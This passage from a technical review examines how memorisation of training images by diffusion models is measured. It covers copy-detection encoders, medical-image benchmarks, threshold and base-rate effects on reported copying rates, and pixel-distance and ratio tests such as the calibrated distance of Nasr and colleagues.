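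In *LCMem*, Dombrowski, Nützel and Kainz (2025) tested 26 existing methods on heavily altered copies of images from five datasets: photographs of faces, two collections of chest X-rays, skin lesions and slices of chest CT scans. The alterations included a rotation of 30 degrees, strong blur and a doubling of the brightness. For each method and dataset, they set the threshold so that 5% of new images would count as copies when compared with the whole training set. They then measured recall, the share of altered copies above the threshold.

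SSCD recovered 97.3% of the copied faces but only 28.4% of the copies in MIMIC, one of the X-ray collections. Its AUC on MIMIC was still 0.998, meaning that a random copy scored higher than a random pair of unrelated images 99.8% of the time. A memorisation test is harder because it takes each image's best match among 91,843 training images. If the comparisons were independent, keeping false matches to 5% of new images would require a threshold that only about one unrelated pair in 1.8 million exceeds. Chest X-rays look so alike that the closest one from another patient can score higher than a damaged copy of the right one.

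A method with a lower AUC can therefore be the better choice. On MIMIC, a perceptual hash, which is a short fingerprint computed by a fixed formula, had an AUC of 0.928 but found 46.8% of the copies. Averaged over the five datasets, it found 56.9% and SSCD found 48.7%. Among the general-purpose encoders, DINOv2 found 17.0%, Inception 12.3%, CLIP 4.7% and MAE 0.0%. An Inception network with random weights found 16.8%. MAE's result shows that features can stay close to the pixels and still fail to find copies at a strict threshold.

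Dombrowski and colleagues' own encoder recovered 69.6% of copies on average across datasets, with the advantage of having been trained on images from the same five collections and many of the same kinds of edit. Even so, it found only 2.6% of the copied skin lesions, while SSCD found 38.3% and the perceptual hash 50.8%, so an encoder's average does not reliably indicate how well it will do on a particular dataset.

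They also tested whether the encoders could recognise a different image of the same person or patient, which matters for privacy. SSCD did so for 2.8% of the pairs, as one would expect from an encoder built to find copies of one image. A version of their encoder trained to recognise identities did so for 49.6%. If the definition of a copy includes a new X-ray from which someone could identify a patient, SSCD is unsuitable, even if it finds altered files well.

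### Encoders for medical images

One remedy is to train the encoder on the same kind of image as the generator. In *Unconditional Latent Diffusion Models Memorize Patient Imaging Data*, Dar, Seyfarth and colleagues (2024) trained contrastive encoders on the generators' own training scans, so that flipped, rotated or slightly recoloured versions of a scan received similar features. For each model assessed, one person labelled 100 pairs, each a training scan and its nearest generated neighbour, as copies or not. The tests found 80.6% to 100% of the pairs labelled as copies and rejected 85.5% to 94.7% of the others. Training the encoder with very small batches reduced the number of copies found in most datasets, but changing the length of the feature vector made little difference.

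The choice of training loss and distance measure is less settled. *Memorization Detection Benchmark for Generative Image models* (2024), which applies its method to a generator of mammograms, compares several networks, losses, pretraining datasets and distances. The best combinations used the triplet margin loss:

$$\max\big(0,\; d(a,p)-d(a,n)+m\big)$$

Here $a$ is an image, $p$ an altered copy of it and $n$ a different image. The loss is zero when $p$ is closer to $a$ than $n$ is by at least the margin $m$. DINOv2, DenseNet121 and ResNet50 all did well with this loss. The best distances were Bray-Curtis, which divides the total difference between two vectors by their total size, and standardised Euclidean distance, which first divides each feature by its standard deviation. Cosine similarity is common in this field, but it may not suit every encoder.

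Scardace, Puglisi and colleagues (2025), in *A Novel Metric for Detecting Memorization in Generative Models*, take a different approach. They start from SSIM, the structural similarity index, which compares the brightness, contrast and local structure of two images. SSIM works well only if the images line up, and it is slow. Their encoder, DeepSSIM, learns to predict it. For each training pair, they align the two images and compute their SSIM, $s_{ab}$. They then flip, rotate and change the contrast of both images at random, and train the encoder $f$ to make this error small:

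$$\left(\frac{f(a)\cdot f(b)}{\lVert f(a)\rVert\,\lVert f(b)\rVert}-s_{ab}\right)^2$$

The cosine similarity of the altered images should thus equal the SSIM of the aligned originals. The researchers chose edits that leave the anatomy intact, because distorting it could teach the encoder to give different patients the same features. DeepSSIM classifies a pair as duplicates if their similarity is above 0.85, similar if it is between 0.6 and 0.85, and different if it is lower.

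For the test, they trained a generator on slices of brain MRI scans under conditions that encourage copying, including repeated images and prompts that contained each scan's identification number. Three experts sorted 13,170 pairs of real and generated slices into the same three classes. The overall measure was the macro F1 score, which combines precision (the share of reported cases that are right) with recall and averages the result over the classes:

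| Method | Macro F1, aligned pairs | Macro F1, shifted or flipped pairs |
|---|---|---|
| SSIM | 99.98% | 30.32% |
| DeepSSIM | 81.55% | 81.00% |
| Method based on SSCD | 29.52% | 30.78% |

The SSCD method found every duplicate among the aligned pairs, but only 29% of the pairs it labelled as duplicates were duplicates. This is partly because its thresholds came from work on other images. But it also barely separated the three classes on a measure that doesn't depend on thresholds, scoring 0.06 against DeepSSIM's 0.35, where 1 is perfect. On chest X-rays the gap was smaller, 0.28 against 0.44, so the SSCD method's low F1 score of 10% there is probably due more to the thresholds.

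Two details make DeepSSIM's lead less certain. First, SSIM agreed with the experts almost perfectly on aligned pairs. Expert judgements rarely match a formula that closely, so the labels may have favoured any encoder trained to imitate SSIM. Second, Scardace and colleagues rebuilt an earlier version of Dar and colleagues' method from its published description because the code wasn't available. The rebuilt version found 1.8% of the duplicates, while Dar and colleagues reported at least 80% on their own data. Differences in the data, the threshold or the reconstruction could each have contributed to this gap, and the published results don't show which did.

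An encoder trained on medical images may still be sensitive to edits it should ignore. In *A Calibrated Memorization Index (MI) for Detecting Training Data Leakage*, Deo, Jia and colleagues (2026) took features from three layers of a network pretrained on MRI scans, whitened them, and combined the similarities so that a pair had to match at every layer. The AUC for finding duplicates was about 1.0 when the copies had added noise or changed brightness, but fell to 0.76 when they were rotated by five degrees and 0.73 when they were mirrored (0.5 is chance). DeepSSIM, which was trained with flips and rotations, performed almost as well on misaligned pairs as on aligned ones.

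Researchers still use SSCD on medical images, sometimes with a second encoder as a check. *What Makes a Good Medical Image Tokenizer?* (2026) reports copying rates near zero under both SSCD and DINOv2, except for retinal scans and pathology slides, the collections with the least variety. The paper attributes these exceptions to the datasets rather than the methods it compares. However, both encoders may have trouble telling such similar images apart.

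### A procedure for choosing

No published ranking can replace a trial on the images that the generator learned from. The trial needs altered copies, which should score high, and look-alikes, which should score low. *Diagnostically Meaningful, Privacy-aware Synthetic Chest CT via Class-Conditional Latent Sampling* (2026) offers a compact model. Its reference set held 16,279 images from 60 patients. The copies were altered images from that set, and the look-alikes were 1,000 images from 30 other patients, altered in the same way. The comparison covered both SSCD and plain pixel correlation. A similar trial for another dataset could go as follows:

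1. Write down which edits still leave a copy and which differences make a new image. If mirror images count as copies, the trial must include mirror images. If two scans of one patient count as different images, it must include such pairs among the look-alikes.

2. Set aside real images that the generator never saw. Separate them by patient, person or scene, because neighbouring slices of a scan are nearly identical and would turn a correct match into an apparent error.

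3. Alter about 1,000 reference images to make the copies. Apply each edit at several strengths, and include crops or pasted regions if partial copying matters. If the generator works on compressed images, as Stable Diffusion does, passing some training images through its compressor and back adds the kind of damage that its real copies will have.

4. Apply the same edits to about 1,000 of the images set aside. If only the copies are blurred, an encoder could separate the two groups by their blur.

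5. Run several candidates: SSCD, a general encoder such as DINOv2, an encoder trained on similar images if there is one, and a pixel measure or perceptual hash. A network with random weights shows how much of a result requires no learning. For each query, record the best score against the full reference set, because a smaller set makes false matches look rarer than they will be.

6. For each candidate, find the threshold that 5% of the look-alikes exceed, and compare the share of copies above it. Report this separately for each edit and each type of image. With 1,000 copies, the standard error of a recall near 50% is about 1.6 percentage points, so a lead of one point means little. A limit of 1% would rest on only ten look-alikes and needs a larger set.

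7. Look at the highest-scoring look-alikes and the lowest-scoring copies. They show whether the encoder misses an edit from the first step or responds to something irrelevant, such as a scanner's label in the corner. Then repeat the measurement for the chosen encoder on fresh images, since the winner among several candidates will partly have been lucky.

If every candidate fails, the remaining option is to train an encoder on similar images, using the edits from the first step. *Scalable next-scale autoregression for medical image generation across anatomical regions* (2026) uses three encoders trained separately in this way, with exact and slightly altered copies as controls. Training more than one encoder shows how much the measured copying rate varies between training runs.

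## Setting the threshold and reporting a rate

After choosing an encoder, a tester must decide how similar two images have to be for one to count as a copy of the other. Published thresholds for SSCD range from 0.5 to 0.9, and hardly any were chosen by measuring how often the test is right at that value.

### Where the usual thresholds come from

The threshold of 0.5 comes from Somepalli and colleagues, who used it to pick out images worth showing. They didn't count how many of the 170 or so Stable Diffusion images above it were copies, or how many copies scored lower. Their ImageNet experiment, where scores reached about 0.65 without any copies, suggests that 0.5 can't be a general rule. Later researchers still use it as a rule of thumb. Jain, Kobayashi and colleagues (2024) write in *Classifier-Free Guidance inside the Attraction Basin May Cause Memorization* that a score above 0.5 can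 suggest memorisation, but they warn of false positives.

*How Diffusion Models Memorize* takes its threshold of 0.7 from *Detecting, Explaining, and Mitigating Memorization in Diffusion Models* (Wen, Liu and colleagues, 2024). Wen and colleagues describe 500 prompts, published by Ryan Webster in 2023, as ones for which the similarity between the generated and the memorised image exceeds 0.7. They give no reason for choosing that number.

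Results for the list show how much the reported rate depends on the rest of the test. *How Diffusion Models Memorize* covers the 446 prompts whose paired training image was available, with 20 generated images for each. Only 135 prompts (30%) produced any image that scored above 0.7 against the paired training image. The list may still be right, because Wen and colleagues explain that some of its prompts reproduce a training image that belongs to a different caption, and others reproduce an image with changed colours or style. Comparing only with the paired image misses the first group, and a threshold of 0.7 may miss some of the second.

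In that experiment a prompt counts as memorised if any of its 20 images passes the threshold, so the share of memorised prompts is not comparable with a share of images. If each image independently had a 1% chance of a false match, about 18% of prompts that never produce a copy would still count as memorised. A prompt that produces a real copy 5% of the time would count as memorised in about 64% of sets of 20 images.

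*Generalization of Diffusion Models Arises with a Balanced Representation Space* uses two cut-offs, 0.9 and 0.5, to collect clear examples of copied and non-copied images for testing another detector, 100 of each for CIFAR-10 and 500 of each for ImageNet. Leaving out doubtful cases makes sense for that test, but it prevents the cut-offs from giving a copying rate. If 3% of a model's images scored above 0.9 and another 7% scored between the cut-offs, the rate could be anywhere from 3% to 10%, even if both labels were always right.

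According to *sscd copy detection*, the documentation for the public SSCD code, 90% of DISC2021 pairs with a similarity above a threshold of 0.75 are copies. This was measured with a version of SSCD trained on DISC2021 images, not the ImageNet version that Somepalli and colleagues used.

### What a match means when copies are rare

Even with the right version of SSCD, the figure of 90% correct matches doesn't carry over to a diffusion model, because it depends on how common copies are.

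Suppose a model generates 10,000 images, and 100 of them (1%) are copies. A test that detects 90% of copies and wrongly flags 1% of the other images will flag 90 copies and 99 other images. About 48% of the 189 flagged images are copies. The tester would report a copying rate of 1.89%, almost double the true rate.

Copies are much more common in DISC2021, where 10,000 of the 50,000 queries have a true match, or one for every four without. If 90% of matches are correct, there are nine correct matches for each false one, so the test must be about 36 times as likely to flag a copy as any other image. In a set with only 1% copies, the same test would give 36/99, or about 0.36, correct matches for each false one, so only about 27% of its matches would be correct. This estimate is rough because it treats each query as a single yes-or-no decision and assumes that a diffusion model's copies are as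 easy to recognise as edited photographs.

A tester who knows the error rates can correct for them. Let $c$ be the true share of copies, $d$ the share of copies that the test detects, and $e$ the share of other images that it wrongly flags. The reported rate is $q=cd+(1-c)e$, so

$$c=\frac{q-e}{d-e}$$

With the numbers above, $(0.0189-0.01)/(0.9-0.01)=0.01$, which is the true rate. But the result is very sensitive to $e$ when copies are rare. If $e$ were 0.5%, the same reported rate would imply a copy rate of 1.55%; if $e$ were 1.5%, it would imply 0.44%. Measuring $e$ on 1,000 new images gives a standard error of about 0.3 percentage points, which is too large to rule out either value of $e$.

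Checking the flagged pairs by eye is often easier. In the example, a person would have to inspect only 189 pairs. This would remove the 99 false alarms but not recover the ten missed copies. A random sample of 200 from the 9,811 unflagged images would contain only 0.2 missed copies on average, so it is better to search for them among the images just below the threshold.

### The size of the reference set

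The false-alarm rate also changes with the number of training images searched, because the test keeps only the best match. Suppose that a new image matches a random training image by chance with probability $p$, and that these matches are independent. With $N$ training images, the probability of at least one false match is

$$1-(1-p)^N\approx1-e^{-Np}$$

The following illustration uses $p$ = one in ten million:

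| Training images searched | Probability of a false match |
|---|---|
| 50,000, as in CIFAR-10 | 0.5% |
| 1 million | 9.5% |
| 12 million, as in the Stable Diffusion search | 70% |
| 2 billion | practically 100% |

To keep false matches at 1%, $p$ can be at most one in five million with 50,000 training images, and one in 1.2 billion with 12 million. A threshold that works on CIFAR-10 may therefore be far too low for a web-scale dataset.

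Matches in real data are not independent, so the probability of a false match usually rises less steeply with the number of training images than the formula predicts. If every picture in the set of 12 million appeared 12 times, there would be only a million different pictures, and the probability would be 9.5% instead of 70%. Chance matches may also be concentrated in a few kinds of image. If only one new image in a hundred could ever match by chance, the probability would never exceed 1%, however many training images were searched. The formula therefore can't replace a trial with real look-alikes.

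### Somepalli and colleagues' copying rates

Searching fewer images reduces false matches but misses copies of any image outside the reference set. Somepalli and colleagues had the computing power to store and search only 12 million images, less than 0.6% of Stable Diffusion's training data.

Dividing the measured rate of 1.88% by 0.006, the fraction of the data searched, doesn't correct for the missing data, because it gives a copying rate of more than 300%. This method fails mainly because many training images have duplicates, and the search needs to contain only one of them. If the duplicates were scattered at random, a search of 0.6% of the data would include a picture that occurs once with a probability of 0.6%, one that occurs 100 times with a probability of 45%, and one that occurs 500 times with a probability of 95%. But the 12 million images searched came from a filter for image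 quality, which probably keeps or drops near-identical pictures together, so the size of the undercount is unknown.

Somepalli and colleagues conclude that their results systematically underestimate copying, partly for this reason and partly because SSCD must miss some copies. However, other features of the design could make the rate too high. The prompts were captions from the training data, which may produce more copies than other prompts would. The researchers acknowledge this, but point out that no standard sample of typical prompts exists and that experienced users also rely on phrases common in the training data. The 1.88% also includes every image above 0.5, whether or not it is a copy. For both reasons, it is not a strict lower limit on how often Stable Diffusion copies in ordinary use. Sampling error matters much less, since a 95% interval based on 9,000 independent images runs from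 about 1.6% to 2.2%.

Somepalli and colleagues could search the whole training set for smaller models. They trained one model on 300 faces from the CelebA collection and another on 3,000, and compared them with a published model trained on the full set of 30,000. They generated 10,000 images from each. Most images from the 300-face model were extremely similar to a training image. The 3,000-face model had much lower similarity scores but still produced occasional blatant copies. The 30,000-face model produced faces that resembled training images but did not reproduce them. Models trained on 100, 1,083 and 8,189 pictures of flowers followed the same trend, and the model trained on 1,083 already generated small variations instead of exact copies.

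These results are shown as histograms of similarity scores, which don't require a threshold. The baseline histogram shows the score between each of a random set of training images and its best match among the remaining training images. If generated images score higher than this baseline, they are closer to the training images than the training images are to one another. For the model trained on all the faces, the two histograms largely overlapped, and there was no long tail of high scores.

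A tester could also use such a baseline to set a threshold, but should first remove duplicates. A few CelebA training images scored above 0.9 against another training image, probably because the collection contains near-duplicates. A threshold high enough to exclude those pairs would also exclude many real copies.

The right threshold may also differ between classes of image. In their ImageNet experiment, Somepalli and colleagues generated 1,000 images for each of 100 classes. The more alike the training images in a class were, the higher the best score of any generated image in that class tended to be, with a correlation of 0.6. Theatre curtains were at the high end and shopping carts at the low end, so a threshold that is right for shopping carts may be too low for theatre curtains.

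### Correcting for ordinary-looking images

Score normalisation reduces this difference between subjects by subtracting an image's average similarity to its nearest neighbours in a background set from its similarity score. Pizzi and colleagues build this correction into the features by appending one number to each vector. The number is the negative of the correction for a generated image and 1 for a training image, so the inner product of the longer vectors is the corrected score. The search has to use the inner product instead of cosine similarity because the vectors no longer have length 1, and rescaling them would change the scores.

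On DISC2021, normalisation raised SimCLR's average precision from 13.1 to 33.9 and DINO's from 32.2 to 53.8, while SSCD gained only 11 points. But the background images there came from a separate set that contained no copies. A tester who took them from a diffusion model's own training data could erase the matches the test is meant to find. Suppose a generated image scores 0.9 against a training photograph, and the background set contains three duplicates of that photograph. Normalisation then subtracts 0.9, leaving a score of zero. This risk is greatest for heavily duplicated images, which Stable Diffusion copies most closely.

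The background set also has to be large. If it is the same size as the reference set and comes from the same source, a new image's best match is equally likely to be in either, however large the two sets are. With 12 million reference images and one million background images, the best match will be in the reference set 12 times out of 13. In that case, normalisation makes different subjects more comparable but removes only part of the effect of searching a large set. Normalisation doesn't change how rare copies are. The tester also has to choose a new threshold, because 0.5 and 0.7 have no particular meaning on the normalised scale.

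### Summarising the scores

Many researchers report the 95th percentile of the best-match scores, the value that 95% of the images do not exceed, instead of the share of images above a threshold. Chen, Liu and Xu (2024) used this measure in *Towards Memorization-Free Diffusion Models*, but warned that the percentile alone may not reflect a substantial group of higher scores. They also reported the share of images above certain thresholds. Kriplani and colleagues illustrate the problem with two distributions that have the same 95th percentile, although one has clearly lower scores from the 96th percentile upwards.

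Suppose, for example, that a model generates 100 images, of which 90 score 0.30, five score 0.45 and five are copies that score 0.95. Fix A lowers the scores of four copies to 0.48. Fix B lowers the scores of all five copies to 0.72. Fix C leaves the copies' scores unchanged and lowers the five scores of 0.45 to 0.35.

| Measure | Before | Fix A | Fix B | Fix C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 95th percentile | 0.45 | 0.45 | 0.45 | 0.35 |
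| Maximum | 0.95 | 0.95 | 0.72 | 0.95 |
| Images above 0.5 | 5 | 1 | 5 | 5 |
| Images above 0.7 | 5 | 1 | 5 | 5 |
| Images above 0.9 | 5 | 1 | 0 | 5 |

The percentile doesn't reflect the improvement under Fix A, but it improves under Fix C, which has no effect on the copies. The same could happen with Stable Diffusion. Only 1.88% of the images in Somepalli and colleagues' search scored above 0.5, so the 95th percentile was below 0.5. A fix could bring all 170 of these images down to just under 0.5 without changing the 95th percentile.

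The 95th percentile is above a given threshold exactly when more than 5% of the images are, so it works better when copying is common. Jain and colleagues tested methods for preventing copies on 500 prompts known to produce them. Without any such method, the mean similarity was 0.551 and the 95th percentile was 0.926. Their own method reduced the mean to 0.261, and an earlier method by Jie Ren and colleagues reduced it to 0.254. Jain and colleagues describe these results as comparable, but the methods differed considerably on the images most likely to be copies. The 95th percentile was 0.868 with Jain's method and 0.672 with Ren's, so more than 5% of the images still scored above 0.7 with Jain's method, compared with at most 5% with Ren's.

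According to Kriplani and colleagues, Chen and colleagues recommend tracking the maximum similarity and the number of images above a threshold. Kriplani and colleagues object that the maximum can depend on a single unusual image. It also depends on the number of images generated. If one image in a thousand is a copy, a sample of 500 has about a 39% chance of containing at least one copy, while a sample of 10,000 almost certainly contains one. Maxima from samples of different sizes are therefore hard to compare.

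Kriplani and colleagues prefer counts taken at several thresholds, because a count at a single threshold doesn't show how far above or below it the scores lie. In the example, Fix B looks useless at 0.7 and completely successful at 0.9.

Kriplani and colleagues tested four methods that change the prompt to reduce copying. In earlier work, these methods had lowered the 95th percentile of SSCD scores by between 3.6% and 16.3%. Kriplani and colleagues instead gave each training image a grey border of random brightness and counted how often the model could reproduce that brightness, at three levels of tolerance. None of the methods produced a meaningful reduction in this count. For the method that had lowered the percentile most, the count rose by 0.6% at the loosest tolerance, fell by 1.8% at the middle one and rose by 5.5% at the strictest.

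This comparison doesn't show that the percentile was misleading, because the two sets of results also differ in the model and in the kind of memorisation measured. It does show that strict thresholds have a drawback, which is that they can leave few images to count. All the changes at the strictest tolerance are multiples of 1/55, as one would expect if the original count were 55 and each method changed it by at most three images. Differences that small could easily be chance. Publishing the number of images behind each percentage would let readers judge this, and a graph of the share of images above every possible threshold would mean they didn't have to rely on a single one.

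Even the full graph can mislead if a method for preventing copies uses the similarity score itself. Chen and colleagues' method steers generation away from images that score too high. When they kept the steering strength constant, some images scored lower because their finest details and the noise in the background had changed, but they were still copies. All the measures in the table could improve in such a case, so someone has to compare the images by eye.

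## Pixel distances and ratio tests

A test that compares pixels directly doesn't depend on what an encoder has learned, and its score has an exact meaning. But raw pixel distances need correcting before they can separate copies from other images, and researchers disagree about how well the corrections work.

### Plain pixel distance

Nicholas Carlini's team set out its method for extracting training images in *Extracting Training Data from Diffusion Models* (Nasr, Hayes and colleagues, 2023). For two images $a$ and $b$, each with $d$ pixel values between 0 and 1, the distance is

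$$\ell_2(a,b)=\sqrt{\frac1d\sum_{i=1}^{d}(a_i-b_i)^2}$$

Saving a picture as a JPEG of quality 50 changes it by about 0.02 on this scale. Stable Diffusion's version of the Ann Graham Lotz photograph is 0.031 from the original. When Nasr and colleagues asked the model for a photograph of Barack Obama, the result was easy to recognise, but they didn't count it as a copy because even the nearest training images were more than 0.3 away.

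Plain distance works best when the tester knows which training image to expect. In the search of Stable Diffusion, each caption pointed to a training image, but the team first looked for repetition among the 500 pictures generated from each caption. Different starting noise normally leads to different pictures, so ten or more nearly identical ones suggested that the model had memorised something. Plain distance also grouped unrelated pictures with grey backgrounds, so the team cut each image into 16 tiles and used the largest distance between matching tiles. They then compared the repeated pictures with the training data. Pixel distance confirmed 94 images, all within 0.15 of the original. By accepting only the tightest groups, the team could identify 50 memorised images with no false alarms.

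Most of the extracted images occurred at least 100 times in the training data, partly because the team had chosen captions of duplicated images. Imagen, a larger model that Google had not released, copied more, reproducing 23 of the 1,000 most duplicated images. The team also tried the 500 images whose CLIP features were furthest from those of their neighbours. Imagen reproduced three of them, though each of the three occurred only once. The same approach found nothing in Stable Diffusion after 10,000 attempts. Duplication therefore makes copying more likely but isn't necessary for it.

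### Why plain images match so easily

The CIFAR-10 models in the same study didn't take prompts, so the team had to compare every generated image with every training image. Even with a threshold of 0.05, nearly all the matches were blue skies and green landscapes.

A short calculation explains this. Take two unrelated grey images with average brightness $m_a$ and $m_b$, and let $s_a$ and $s_b$ be the standard deviations of their pixel values, which measure contrast. If their patterns are uncorrelated, then

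$$\ell_2(a,b)^2=(m_a-m_b)^2+s_a^2+s_b^2$$

Two detailed photographs with a contrast of 0.25 are at least 0.35 apart, even if they are equally bright. Two skies with a contrast of 0.03 can be only 0.04 apart. A threshold of 0.05 would therefore match the skies but miss a copy of a detailed photograph that was 0.07 from the original. Blurring a generated image also brings it closer to unrelated training images, because it lowers the image's contrast.

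On CIFAR-10, Nasr and colleagues also tried SSIM and the distance between features from CLIP, a general-purpose encoder. Neither identified copies reliably.

### The calibrated distance

Their solution was to ask whether the nearest training image is unusually near. Let $\hat x$ be a generated image, $x$ its nearest training image and $S$ the set of its $n$ nearest training images. The calibrated pixel distance is

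$$\ell(\hat x,x;S)=\frac{\ell_2(\hat x,x)}{\alpha\cdot\frac1n\sum_{y\in S}\ell_2(\hat x,y)}$$

The team used $n=50$ and $\alpha=0.5$, and found the results didn't depend much on either choice. With these values, a score below 1 means the nearest image is less than half as far away as the 50 nearest images are on average.

They illustrate the idea with two generated images. One shows a blue sky, and its nearest training image is 0.06 away, but many other training images are just as close. If all 50 neighbours were at that distance, the score would be 2. The other image is 0.07 from its nearest neighbour, while almost all other training images are more than 0.2 away. If the other 49 neighbours were at 0.2, the score would be about 0.71. The second image is the copy, although it is farther from its nearest training image.

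Nasr and colleagues used this measure to count 1,280 CIFAR-10 images extracted from 16 models, each trained on a random half of the dataset. Sharma and Martiniani object that the procedure relies on a searchable training set and several models. Any test of this kind needs a searchable training set, but it doesn't always need several models. Nasr and colleagues also tested two published diffusion models trained on all of CIFAR-10, and extracted 232 and 301 images from about a million generations each. They extracted between 49 and 150 images from each of five GANs, an older type of image generator.

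All these figures are counts of distinct training images, so they aren't copying rates. The team removed 5,275 near-duplicates from CIFAR-10 and trained again, which lowered the count from 1,280 to 986.

### The ratio test

A simpler correction compares the nearest training image with the second nearest. Buchanan and colleagues credit this test to Yoon and colleagues, who proposed it in 2023. If $x^{(1)}$ and $x^{(2)}$ are the two nearest training images, the generated image $\hat x$ is a copy when

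$$\lVert\hat x-x^{(1)}\rVert^2\le c\,\lVert\hat x-x^{(2)}\rVert^2$$

Buchanan and colleagues set $c=1/9$. Since the distances are squared, this means that the nearest image must be at most a third as far away as the second nearest. Squared distances of 4 and 40 pass, because 40/9 is about 4.4, but 4 and 30 fail, because 30/9 is about 3.3. Someone who used $c=1/3$ by mistake would accept squared distances of 4 and 13.

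Theorists still used the test in 2026. Dodson and colleagues used the one-third rule, while Merger and Goldt (2026), in *Local Coverage Governs Memorization in Diffusion Models*, used several cut-offs and show individual results for a far stricter ratio of 0.1. The pair with squared distances of 4 and 40 has a ratio of 0.32, so it passes the one-third rule but not the 0.1 cut-off. Anyone reporting a copying rate from a ratio test therefore needs to state the cut-off and whether it applies to distances or squared distances.

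### What happens with duplicates

Suppose the training image in the first example occurs twice in the training set. The two smallest squared distances are now 4 and 4, so the test no longer flags the generated image, although that image has not changed. The test thus misses copies of duplicated images, which models are most likely to copy.

Near-duplicates cause the same problem. If two versions of a photograph are a distance $D$ apart, and a generated image is $d_1$ from the nearer one, then by the triangle inequality it is at most $d_1+D$ from the other. The one-third rule requires this second distance to be at least $3d_1$, so $d_1$ can be at most $D/2$. If the second version is a JPEG that differs from the first by 0.02, a copy must be within 0.01 of one of them to pass. The copy of the Lotz photograph, at 0.031, would fail.

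The calibrated distance tolerates some duplication because it averages over 50 neighbours. In the example with distances of 2 and about 6.3, if all the other neighbours are also 6.3 away, the score is 0.65 when the image occurs twice and stays below 1 until it occurs 27 times. This tolerance is enough for most small datasets but not for the images that Stable Diffusion copies most, many of which occur at least 100 times.

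Duplicates also complicate comparisons between training sets of different sizes, such as Dodson and colleagues' finding of 92.2% copies with 1,000 CIFAR-10 images and none with all 50,000. If the 5,275 near-duplicates formed separate pairs, a random 1,000 images would contain about two complete pairs. Copies of nearly all images in the small set can therefore pass the test, while copies of thousands of images in the full set are hard to detect. The second-nearest image also tends to be closer in a larger set, so an imperfect copy is less likely to pass.

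These effects can't plausibly explain a drop from 92.2% to zero, but they could matter for smaller differences. The zero comes from only 256 images, so the true rate may be above zero. A true rate of 1% would produce no copies in a sample that small about 8% of the time. Nasr and colleagues' counts for models trained on the full collection suggest that the rate could be as low as 0.02% to 0.03%, in which case a sample of 256 images would almost never include a copy.

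Merger and Goldt's main finding is that models copied isolated CIFAR-10 training images most. They measured isolation by an image's average squared distance to its ten nearest neighbours. Their theory predicts this pattern, but part of it could come from the ratio test, which detects copies of isolated images more easily because the second-nearest image is further away. This wouldn't matter if the copies were so close to the originals that they would pass the test anywhere. Merger and Goldt ran the same measurement on test images, which shows what to expect without memorisation, but this comparison doesn't measure how many imperfect copies the test misses in crowded regions.

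A tester can avoid most of these problems by removing duplicates from the reference set before the search. Alternatively, the tester can keep the duplicates and ignore any neighbour very close to the matched training image, so that the second distance always refers to a different picture.

### False matches on simple images

Both corrections assume that several training images lie at similar distances from a new image. Whether this is true depends on how many independent ways images of that kind can vary. Single-colour images can vary in only three ways, the amounts of red, green and blue.

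Suppose that the training images are spread evenly over $m$ such directions. Once we know the distance to the second-nearest image, the nearest is equally likely to be anywhere inside the ball with that radius. It lies within a third of the radius with probability $(1/3)^m$, the ratio of the two volumes. For single-colour images this is 1/27, so the ratio test would call 3.7% of new ones copies. A similar calculation for the calibrated distance, with 50 neighbours and a cut-off of 1, gives much higher rates:

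| Independent directions | False matches, one-third rule | False matches, calibrated distance |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 3.7% | about 93% |
| 5 | 0.4% | about 47% |
| 10 | 0.002% | about 2% |
| 20 | practically 0 | about 0.002% |

The calibrated distance does so badly in the first row because the 50 neighbours fill a small ball, and one of them is usually much closer to the centre than the average. Real skies contain some texture, which adds a similar amount to all the squared distances and makes them more equal. This is why the sky in Nasr and colleagues' example scored as it should, but smoother images are closer to the simple case.

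The ratio test works well for Buchanan and colleagues' purposes. They drew most of their training data from high-dimensional random distributions, where exact duplicates don't occur and chance matches are negligible. Their more realistic data consist of clothing shapes in random colours. If a model generated these shapes in new colours, the test might wrongly label a few per cent of its images as copies. They say memorisation starts when the test labels 10% of images as copies, so an error of that size wouldn't change their conclusions much.

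### The search across 41 models

Stein and colleagues carried out the largest search with a calibrated distance. They generated 100,000 images from each of 41 models, including diffusion models, GANs and other types. Thirteen were trained on CIFAR-10, eleven on ImageNet, nine on the face portraits in FFHQ and eight on the bedroom photographs in LSUN-Bedroom. Most of the CIFAR-10 models produced nearly exact copies, and the more complex models tended to produce more. For the other three datasets, the researchers found no conclusive pixel-level copies.

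The researchers found some reconstructive copies on ImageNet and LSUN-Bedroom. For DiT-XL-2, a diffusion model trained on ImageNet, these made up less than 0.5% of the images. But in some cases the generated image was hardly closer to the matched training image than that training image was to its own neighbours. They treated these cases as possible failures of the measure and declined to report a total.

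The lack of pixel-level copies on the larger datasets is good evidence that such copies were rare in ordinary generation, but much weaker evidence about what the models retain. Nasr and colleagues extracted 94 images from Stable Diffusion by generating 175 million. If each of the 94 had appeared only ten times, the minimum their search required, copies would have made up about one in 186,000 generated images, and a random sample of 100,000 could easily have contained none.

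Unlike the formula above, Stein and colleagues' formula divides the distance to the matched training image by that training image's average distance to its own $k$ nearest neighbours, and it omits the factor $\alpha$. This difference may come from Nasr and colleagues' explanation of their formula, which calls $\hat x$ the training image even though their example measures distances from a generated one. The search on ImageNet was also weak because Stein and colleagues used $k=3$ there, compared with $k=50$ for three of the datasets, and searched only within each class.

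Because the score averages over only three neighbours, duplicates can change it a lot. Suppose a generated image is 2 away from a training image whose three nearest neighbours are each 6 away. The score is 2/6, or 0.33. If two of those neighbours are instead exact duplicates of the training image, the average distance drops to 2 and the score rises to 1, so the copy no longer stands out. If all three are duplicates, the denominator is zero. The search could therefore have missed copies of repeated ImageNet pictures, as well as copies of any picture from another class.

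### Is the calibrated distance reliable?

Stein and colleagues call the calibrated distance "a reliable way to identify memorized samples", though laborious. Kriplani and colleagues found it unsatisfactory. They trained diffusion models on CIFAR-10, generated 5,000 images and looked at the ten with the lowest calibrated distances. Most were blurry pictures of a single colour, whose nearest training images were also nearly plain. Kriplani and colleagues concluded that the generated images weren't copies, because they shared no distinctive detail with those training images.

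The two groups used the measure differently:

| | Stein and colleagues | Kriplani and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 models | 13 published models of several types | Their own class-conditional diffusion models, trained for 500 epochs |
| Images generated | 100,000 per model | 5,000 |
| Neighbours in the denominator | 50 nearest to the matched training image | 50 nearest to the generated image |
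| Cut-off | Tuned by hand | None; they inspected the ten lowest scores |

The number of images probably matters most. At the rates Nasr and colleagues found for the two published diffusion models, 5,000 images would contain only one or two copies if the models seldom generated the same copy twice. Even a perfect measure would then fill most of the top ten places with images that aren't copies, and one would expect these to be plain images. The result shows which false matches rank highest, but not how many would pass a well-chosen cut-off.

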